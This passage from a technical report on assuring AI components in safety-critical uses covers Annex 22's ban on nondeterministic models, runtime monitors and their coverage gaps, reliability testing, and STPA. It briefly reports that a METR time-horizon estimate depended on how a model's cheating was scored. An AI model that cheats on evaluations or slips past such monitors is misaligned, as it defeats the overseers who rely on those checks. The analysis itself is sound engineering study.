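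- A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- When a model explains its answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how the answer came about.
- The probability a model assigns to a word does not measure whether the statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold has little to work with.
- A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can alter it without the manufacturer noticing.

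Each of these is a better reason for exclusion than varying output, and none of them follows from varying output.

### Industry's case for a risk-based rule

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, as EMA (2026) recorded after a February meeting with trade associations. The associations wanted the option of using generative AI even in critical applications, within a risk-based framework. ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, asked the drafters to set out expectations for such models rather than exclude them. IFPMA, the international federation of drug makers, objects to the draft's "very prescriptive" and restrictive wording in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026). It wants regulators to start from existing quality risk management and add requirements only for hazards that existing rules do not cover.

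The draft is already partly risk-based, because it separates critical from non-critical uses. The dispute is about critical uses, where industry would let a manufacturer argue that a particular use is safe enough and the draft would not.

The best example from industry is visual inspection. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, points out that human inspectors miss defects and that the same person performs differently from one day to the next. Factories therefore have people inspect a set of known vials many times to find each vial's rejection probability, then require an automated system to do at least as well. If inspectors reject a vial containing a glass splinter nine times out of ten, a machine that rejects it 97 times out of 100 is an improvement, although neither always gives the same answer.

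This argument works for vials because a factory can make defective ones on purpose and knows which defects matter. It is weaker for a model that writes investigation reports, since nobody has a list of the mistakes it might make. Klimas also concedes that AI can fail more abruptly and more systemically than people. A fault in one model affects all twenty inspection lines at once, whereas twenty inspectors perform badly at different times. According to Drapeau, most manufacturers have never measured the error rate of the people a model would replace, so they could not show that the model was at least as good.

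### The workshop and the position now

EMA took the comments to a workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session of the drafting group on 1 July. Most of the questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* are about guardrails, controls that check or restrict a model's inputs and outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or catch invented data and wrong recommendations, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions need more than any combination of guardrails and human oversight can provide. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations lead all six topics. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but industry's role in presenting the evidence is relevant to anyone reading the workshop's report.

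Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters have to decide whether to keep asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic, or to ask instead how it affects product quality and patient safety and how the manufacturer can reduce the risks.

They have not announced a decision. In February EMA expected to publish the annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

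The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed the drafting but took a different approach in its own draft guidance of January 2025. Drapeau explains that the guidance proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. The FDA still acts against careless use, and in April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit.

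### Repeatable output can still be wrong

Like the stop-sign classifier, a factory's model can be wrong in the same way every time. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online a drug maker that used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of incidents in its factories. Its quality team approved each grade. When the team compared sites, it found that one packaging site had never received a grade above medium, although some of its incidents should have counted as high risk. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which the packaging site's reports did not contain. Rerunning the tool on a misgraded report would probably have produced the same grade.

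The term "identical inputs" may also mean little in a factory. Two photographs of the same vial differ in sensor noise and the angle of the glass, so a deterministic model may accept the vial the first time and reject it the second.

Suppose a deterministic model misses 2% of cracked vials, and a model whose output varies misses 1%. If 2% meets the acceptance criteria, the draft allows the deterministic model but bans the better one. The factory could even exploit the variation by running the better model twice and rejecting the vial if either run finds a crack. If the misses were purely random, only 1 cracked vial in 10,000 would get through. In practice, some cracks would be hard to see on every run, so the gain would be smaller.

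### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model scores every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software randomly picks a token other than the top-scoring one. At temperature zero it always picks the top-scoring token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

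The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

A server processes many users' requests together, and its routines split up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The numerical difference is tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in a random order for the variation, but He and colleagues found that the usual routines give exactly the same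 result each time they receive the same batch.

The team rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. A manufacturer that controls its own servers could therefore make a model deterministic, though it would run more slowly and its answers would be no more accurate. Such a model would meet the condition from which the drafters derived their ban on language models, and would still be excluded only because the ban names language models explicitly.

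An inspector can quickly check whether a component meets the criterion, and at present the criterion keeps out most of the models that have the four problems Drapeau lists. But a rule that addressed those problems directly would work better. It could require test data that was demonstrably never used to develop the model, a confidence score that matches how often the model is right, and a version that nobody can change without the manufacturer's agreement.

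### The Simplex design

A manufacturer that encloses a component accepts that the component will sometimes be wrong and tries to stop its errors from doing harm. Lui Sha and colleagues developed one such arrangement, the Simplex design, in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly stands by. A runtime monitor hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller could keep it safe.

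The design began as a way to upgrade control software on a running system, with the trusted version ready to take over if the new one malfunctioned. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which had a new normal flight controller and a backup that used control laws from the older 747. The same arrangement suits a controller trained on data.

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an AI component drives a warehouse vehicle at 3 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes v²/2a, or 2.25 metres. The brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, which adds 0.6 metres, for a total of 2.85 metres. But if the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the AI might start accelerating at 1 metre per second squared just after a check. By the next check, the vehicle has travelled another 0.3 metres and is moving at 3.1 metres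 per second, which raises the total to about 3.3 metres. The monitor should therefore start braking when an obstacle is 3.3 metres away, plus a margin.

The main attraction of this design is that the calculation does not depend on how the AI works or why it might fail. However, it assumes that the obstacle is stationary. Somebody walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second would cover another 2.8 metres before it stopped, so a monitor designed for shelves and pallets would brake much too late to avoid them.

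### How much a monitor reduces the risk

The monitor's coverage is the share of dangerous cases that it can recognise. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours, the monitor covers 99% of dangerous cases, and it fails once per 1,000 demands, for example because a relay sticks. A dangerous command gets through if the monitor does not cover it (0.01), or if the monitor covers it but fails (0.99 × 0.001). The residual rate is

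10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or once in about 91,000 hours. The gaps in coverage account for 91% of it. Changing one figure at a time shows where improvement pays:

| Coverage | Monitor fails when called upon | Dangerous commands that get through, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | Never | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
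| 99.99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁶ |

SIL 1 in continuous use requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. At 99% coverage, the system would slightly exceed that limit even if the monitor never broke down. At 99.9% coverage, the system would be well within the limit with the original monitor. The monitor's own reliability starts to matter as much as the gaps in its coverage only at around 99.9%. Coverage is harder to improve than reliability, because engineers have to think of dangerous cases they have so far missed, whereas they already know how to make a relay more reliable.

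The monitor's 99% catch rate also needs evidence. To support it with 95% confidence, engineers would have to see the monitor catch about 300 independent dangerous commands without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The AI produces one every 1,000 hours, so waiting for 300 would take about 34 years. Engineers can inject artificial dangerous commands instead, but if the people who designed the monitor also invent the commands, they will tend to overlook the same cases in both.

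Even with enclosure, engineers still need to know how often the AI fails. If a new use raises the rate of dangerous commands tenfold, to one per 100 hours, the residual rate also rises tenfold. The formula also assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the AI's errors, which would be false if both relied on the same dirty camera. And a more cautious monitor usually stops the machine unnecessarily more often, much as the second fuel valve made the engine more likely to get no fuel.

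### Where no simple limit exists

Monitors work well when engineers can define the danger as a measurable quantity, such as speed, distance or dose, crossing a set limit. ISO/IEC's TR 5469 relies on this when it allows AI outside a conventional safety function that catches its errors. But a limit catches only some errors. If a pump caps a painkiller at 10 milligrams an hour, an AI controller cannot give 100, but it can give 8 to a patient who tolerates only 2. The system also needs a safe fallback. A warehouse vehicle can stop and a doubtful vial can go to a human inspector, but an aircraft about to land needs a fallback that can fly it.

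Free text has no such quantity. Suppose a language model wrongly writes in an investigation report that a filter passed its integrity test. A conventional program could catch that error by checking the test record, if somebody had foreseen it. The next report might blame the wrong machine or leave out an earlier incident, and no list of checks covers everything a report can get wrong. Developers often use a second language model as the guardrail, but this gives up the main advantage of Simplex, which is that its monitor is simple enough to verify. They then have to measure the guardrail's coverage by testing, which leaves the same doubts about unlisted inputs as with the first model.

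Program code is an intermediate case. Conventional tools can reject code that does not compile or that calls a forbidden function, but they cannot decide in general whether a program will do what its users need. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. If an AI component changes the tank controller's shut-off level from 90% to 99%, the new code is still valid. A separate float switch that closes the valve at 95% would prevent an overflow anyway, because it responds to the liquid level and does not depend on the code. Engineers can enclose AI-written code in this way when its harmful effects pass through something they can limit. They have no equivalent of the float switch for code that calculates which batches of a medicine passed their tests, because a wrong answer looks just like a right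 one.

Some opponents of the ban would still keep a few exclusions for this reason. Klimas, who compares the draft to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, accepts that the ban may have to remain for irreversible batch release decisions and for fully autonomous controls with no independent layer to catch their mistakes.

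## The view that a measured failure rate is enough

Someone who knows nothing about relays can still switch one on and off 10,000 times and count how often it sticks. Some reliability engineers would treat an AI component the same way, and rely on it as far as tests on its operational profile justify. They wouldn't have to interpret the weights, write a complete specification or judge how careful the developers were. They would only need inputs in the same mix as in real use, and a way to tell whether each output is acceptable.

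This approach meets Ladkin's objection to process standards because it produces a failure rate that engineers can put into a fault tree next to the rates for valves and sensors. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise see no good reason to exempt software when a project quantifies its other risks. But they also show that testing can establish little when the required failure rate is very low.

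### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of what happened before. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n to be large enough that a component this bad would rarely get through, so they choose a small probability α, often 5%, and set (1 − p)ⁿ = α. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the team needs about 46,000 failure-free tests.

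The rule also works in reverse. After n tests without a failure, developers can claim a failure rate below about 3/n. If the runway camera had made no errors on 10,000 independent images, its developers could have claimed an error rate below 0.03%. With Hoeffding's inequality, they could have claimed only a rate below 1.2%, because its margin of error doesn't shrink when errors are rare.

A test with some failures can still support the claim of 1 in 10,000, but it has to be longer:

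| Failures during the test | Demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The team has to choose the row before it starts the test. Suppose it plans 30,000 demands, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 47,000. A component with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 demands would pass under this procedure about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The team also has to keep the component unchanged during the test, because a repaired or retrained component is a different one.

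For a component in continuous use with a constant failure rate λ, the same reasoning gives about 3/λ failure-free hours. Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so to demonstrate it, one unit would have to run for 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

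### The limits that two papers described in 1993

In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether a cleverer test could avoid the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see one failure. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

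Developers normally repair faults as they find them, so they might hope to avoid the wait by using a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that if the trend continued and the program received ten inputs a second, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

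Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini show this in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

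They reach the same limit by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them on the evidence. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure to have the same chance of a billion more.

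Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the paper's ten-hour requirement in about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because their subject was real-time control, but many AI components are of this kind. A network that inspects vials can process a year's photographs in an afternoon. However, testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs a minute per answer, checking 30,000 answers takes 500 hours.

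In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The dependability that can be claimed from such tests is limited by trust in the test equipment and in the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. If an automatic checker cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, more tests will not reveal it. They also complained that people quoted them as setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for software. They had set none, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. The 10⁻⁴ figure does appear in their 1993 paper, but as the lowest probability of failure on demand that British nuclear guidance allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software.

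### The objection that software is not a coin

Every formula so far assumes that each demand fails independently and with the same probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that most software does not behave like this. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it passes 65,535 tests and then is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, as the arithmetic assumes.

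They prefer formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and they cite civil aviation's safety record. Airliners had flown for nearly 30 years with software developed under the DO-178B standard, which assigns no failure rates to software. In that time, investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to such software failing to implement its requirements.

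Daniels and Tudor's examples are good, but they count less against some AI components than against ordinary programs. A frozen image classifier that handles each picture separately has no counter and no memory of earlier pictures. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin model might suit a simple interlock that stores nothing between uses. The leap-day problem still applies to the classifier, because its surroundings can change in ways that the test never covered. For example, a test that ran from March to November may not have included any snow. Their whole objection applies to a language-model agent that keeps notes and works for hours, because it also has memory.

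Their alternative is hard to apply to learned components, which lack the formal specification that a proof requires. The aviation record also provides little evidence about these components, because it comes from programs that had specifications. Measurement is therefore the main source of evidence about how often a learned component fails, but it is still subject to Daniels and Tudor's doubts about whether future demands will resemble past ones.

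### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers know apart from the test result, such as whether the same team's earlier models did well or whether the new model passed a demanding review. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge through a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p before the test. But few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution, and one chosen for convenience can determine the answer.

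Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to justify only a few points on the prior distribution. For example, an assessor might defend the single statement "I am 90% sure that this component fails less than once in 100,000 demands." The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with this statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the whole 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, the value in the good range at which a clean test is least likely. The other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, where the component is unacceptable but has the best chance of slipping through. After k clean demands, the two possibilities have weights

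A = 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ᵏ and B = 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ᵏ

and the probability that the component is good enough is A/(A + B). This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean demands, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. The saving depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Belief before testing that p is below 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
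| 95% | None |

An assessor who is already 95% sure that the component is good enough needs no test, so a reviewer should examine the initial belief as closely as the test results. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% means that a component that fails once in 10,000 demands would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas in the Bayesian calculation it is the assessor's own probability that the component is good enough.

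When the assessor's beliefs are weak, the method requires more testing than a conventional Bayesian analysis. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the general solution for the chance that software will handle its next m demands without failure. They compared it with a common prior that treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% chance of handling the next 46. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three ranges of p, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The requirement then rises to 46,861 demands without failure. If one failure occurs, it rises to 52,320 demands. If the assessor has specified only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance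 of future success to zero.

The belief that a program has no faults reduces the required testing most, but AI developers can hardly claim it. An assessor of a short conventional program may have reason to believe this, a case that Salako and Muhammad also cover. If the assessor is 90% sure that the program has no faults, then after a clean test the worst-case chance of it running without failure for another period of the same length is about 97%. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knows nothing beforehand, the chance is 50%, and reaching 97% would take a test about 37 times as long. A model with millions of learned weights almost certainly errs on some input in its domain, so its assessor can only argue that errors are rare.

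A track record could support such an argument. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who knows nothing about a development method except that it has succeeded in all n previous projects. The chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. But establishing that each of the eight earlier models failed less than once in 100,000 demands requires records of about 300,000 demands without a failure for each model. A company whose models already handle millions of requests might have such records if it also checked the answers. The assessor would still have to argue that the new model is comparable to the earlier ones.

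The method also relies on the coin model's assumption that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that in earlier work, small departures from independence could significantly change the conservative results.

### Measured failure rates for language models

Most published scores for language models are percentages of correct answers on a fixed set of questions. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such scores into engineering reliability estimates, which depend on an operational profile. Their method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain influence the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when data are scarce. The assessor gives a range of priors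 rather than one, so the result is a band instead of a single curve. The assessor then weights the subdomains by how often users need each.

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, all since superseded, on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of the yes/no questions in one reading set (BoolQ) correctly, but only 55% of the multiple-choice school questions in the other (RACE-H). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The reliability that a user experiences follows from the mix:

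| Share of school questions in a user's reading tasks | GPT-4o correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

Two people could therefore use the same version of GPT-4o in the same month and see failure rates of 13% and 41%, so a single published rate would be wrong for both. The exact gap is less certain than the principle, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues contradict themselves about the school questions. Their accuracy table gives GPT-4o 55% and Claude Haiku 3.5 86%, but they rank GPT-4o above Haiku in describing their graphs.

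They also had no record of what real users ask, so they weighted the subdomains by the number of questions in each set. A simulation suggests that the choice of weights matters more than the choice of statistical method. The true reliability was 58.6%, but when they used weights based on dataset size instead of the true ones, a simple textbook model estimated 57.3% and HIP-LLM gave a range of 57.1% to 57.5%. HIP-LLM has the advantage of showing how much the estimate depends on the assessor's beliefs, but it cannot correct wrong assumptions about what users ask.

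HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of the last one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that it does not cover agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

Another weakness of ordinary benchmarks is that they often ask the model each question only once. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers run parts hot or at high voltage to expose weaknesses quickly. It used about 90 safety and security prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. In the shallow test, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. In the deep test, each model answered the same prompts many more times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores in the shallow test sometimes had substantially different failure rates in the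 deep one.

Three attempts are too few to reveal rare failures. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt once in 50 attempts, the testers would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Repeating the same prompts is no substitute for testing new ones. If testers run 90 prompts 1,000 times each and see no failures, more than 3% of all prompts could still cause failures, even if the 90 were a random sample of what users ask. Broadwater treats the repeated answers as independent, but acknowledges that shared server conditions could make the estimates look more certain than they are.

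### Task length and the definition of failure

A failure rate per task also means little unless we know how long the task is. In HIP-LLM's overall estimates, the four models had an 80% to 87% chance of completing the next task correctly. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing ten in a row correctly is 11% to 25%. An assessor who counted ten tasks as one would therefore report a much higher failure rate for the same model.

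METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives the model a horizon of about 3 hours at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the task by at least a factor of five.

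Safety functions need a success rate much higher than 80%. METR fits its results with a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of task length. If such a curve passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours, it reaches 90% at a little over an hour and 99% at about four minutes. If the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is shorter still. This extrapolation from two points is too weak a basis for certifying a system, but it shows how misleading a 50% horizon would be as a guide to dependable use.

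The result depends just as much on what the assessor counts as failure. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored.

A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater counts an answer as a failure unless an automated judge labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish counts as well as harmful advice. An operator who counted only harmful answers would get a lower rate from the same answers. The four models in the HIP-LLM study solved about 45% of the basic Python problems at the first attempt. If a user accepts a success in any of five attempts, that could rise to as much as 95%, though in practice it would rise less, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. The looser definition is reasonable for a programmer who tests every attempt, but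 not for a component that closes a valve, which gets only one attempt.

For a conventional component, a specification usually settles what counts as a failure. Before an AI component is tested, the assessor has to define the unit of use and what counts as a failure, and choose the person or program that will judge each output. Otherwise, the developer can get almost any failure rate by choosing among definitions afterwards.

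### Which safety integrity levels testing can reach

With those choices fixed, the zero-failure rule shows how much testing each SIL requires. The figures below are for 95% confidence that a component is just inside the band:

| SIL | Clean demands, for a function called on at most once a year | Clean hours, for a function in continuous use | Time with 1,000 identical copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
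| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 13 days |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 4 months |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34 years |

IEC 61508 has an advisory annex on software with a service history, and Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table. The table's figures for failure-free operation are ten times as high because they use the stricter end of each band. For SIL 4, they are 300,000 demands or 3 billion hours.

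For functions that act only on demand, testing can demonstrate SIL 1 and SIL 2 fairly easily, and SIL 3 if the team has an oracle it can trust. A computer can also run enough tests for SIL 4, since it can present 300,000 images to a network in a day, but it is hard to find that many independent and realistic demands. A function that the plant needs once a year will never supply them, so engineers have to simulate them, and any error in the simulation or the checking then matters more than the number of tests. The British nuclear limit of 10⁻⁴, the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, seems a sensible limit for most projects too.

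For continuous use, a large fleet can demonstrate SIL 1 or SIL 2 if every copy runs the same version under representative conditions and someone would notice a dangerous failure. Demonstrating SIL 3 would take 1,000 copies more than three years, and few developers leave a model unchanged for that long. Testing before release cannot demonstrate SIL 4, as Butler and Finelli argued in the case of flight control.

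Many language-model uses fall short of even the lowest safety integrity level. For a function used on demand, SIL 1 requires a dangerous failure in fewer than one use in ten, and the models in the HIP-LLM study got 13% to 20% of tasks wrong. They could meet the limit only if most of their mistakes were harmless, which the designers would have to show for their own system. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need ultra-high reliability. For example, an AI component that fails once in 100 demands and a separate float switch that fails once in 1,000 could together achieve a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, provided that the two fail independently.

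## The view that component failure is the wrong starting point

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that many accidents happen even when every part works as its designers intended, so an analyst who looks only at failure rates will miss them.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs detected touchdown but also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody mentioned them in the software requirements. The programmers started the landing software early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though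 the legs, sensors and software all worked as specified.

People can be part of such an accident too. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

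Fault trees and FMEA divide a system into parts, study the parts and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, which was roughly true of older electromechanical systems. Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Designers have to keep the whole system within certain limits, and a broken part is only one way the system can exceed those limits.

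### STPA on a model that proposes insulin doses

Leveson's method for finding such accidents in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Suppose a hospital uses a model that proposes each mealtime insulin dose from the patient's weight, blood sugar and planned meal. A nurse accepts or changes the dose and injects it.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, here the injury or death of a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that a patient has more insulin in the body than the food they have eaten requires, and another is that they have too little. "The model makes a mistake" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. If the team started from causes, it would tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

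The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The doctor sets limits on treatment, the nurse gives insulin, and the insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar. Blood sugar readings and meal records go back to the model and the nurse. The diagram also includes the hospital kitchen, because its software supplies the meal records. An FMEA of the model alone would probably leave the kitchen out.

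In the third step the team takes each control action and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for "the nurse gives insulin" |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The nurse gives none, although the patient is eating and has high blood sugar |
| Provided | The nurse gives the full mealtime dose to a patient who is not eating |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse gives the dose an hour before the meal arrives |
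| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable to an injection, but a nurse could leave an insulin drip running after the patient stops eating |

Leveson and Thomas state that these types are provably complete, but the team still has to think of the circumstances, such as a patient who misses a meal.

The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. People and software act on what Thomas (2024) calls a process model, a representation of the system's state that can be wrong. Suppose the kitchen's software records a meal as served when the tray leaves the kitchen, but a porter takes the patient for a scan before the tray arrives. Based on that record, the AI model proposes eight units of insulin, the right dose for a patient who eats the meal. The nurse sees the same record and gives the injection, and the patient's blood sugar falls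 dangerously low.

The kitchen's software met its specification, the model calculated correctly from its inputs, and the nurse followed the procedure. A test that compared the model's proposals with those of experts would also count this proposal as correct. The team can derive a new requirement from the scenario, for example that the nurse must confirm that the patient has food before the screen shows a dose.

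The last step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, by Leveson's co-author Thomas (2025), presents a more formal procedure for it, meant to help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers look for gaps.

### Hazards without a fault in the car standard

ISO 26262 focuses on malfunctions, which left a gap once cars began to brake and steer using camera and radar data. ISO filled the gap with a preliminary specification on the "safety of the intended functionality" in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022.

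Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* compares the traditional account of how hazards arise with the one in ISO 21448. In the traditional account, a fault causes an error, the error causes a failure, and the failure creates a hazard. In ISO 21448, a hazard arises when a functional insufficiency combines with a triggering condition. For example, a network that recognises pedestrians poorly in low sun has an insufficiency, but it does no harm until the car approaches a pedestrian in low sun. Developers therefore have to look for both weaknesses in the design and the situations that expose them.

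Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, added such pairs of weakness and trigger to ordinary fault trees. He tried the method on a small rover that avoids collisions using ultrasonic sensors and a camera with a neural network. The trees showed which combinations of failures and weaknesses could cause a collision. This counts against Leveson and Thomas's claim that methods that divide up a system cannot find design flaws, since a fault tree can include a design flaw once somebody has thought of it. But Zeller could not calculate the probability of the top event, because nobody yet had a way to quantify the weaknesses.

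### When an accurate output is hazardous

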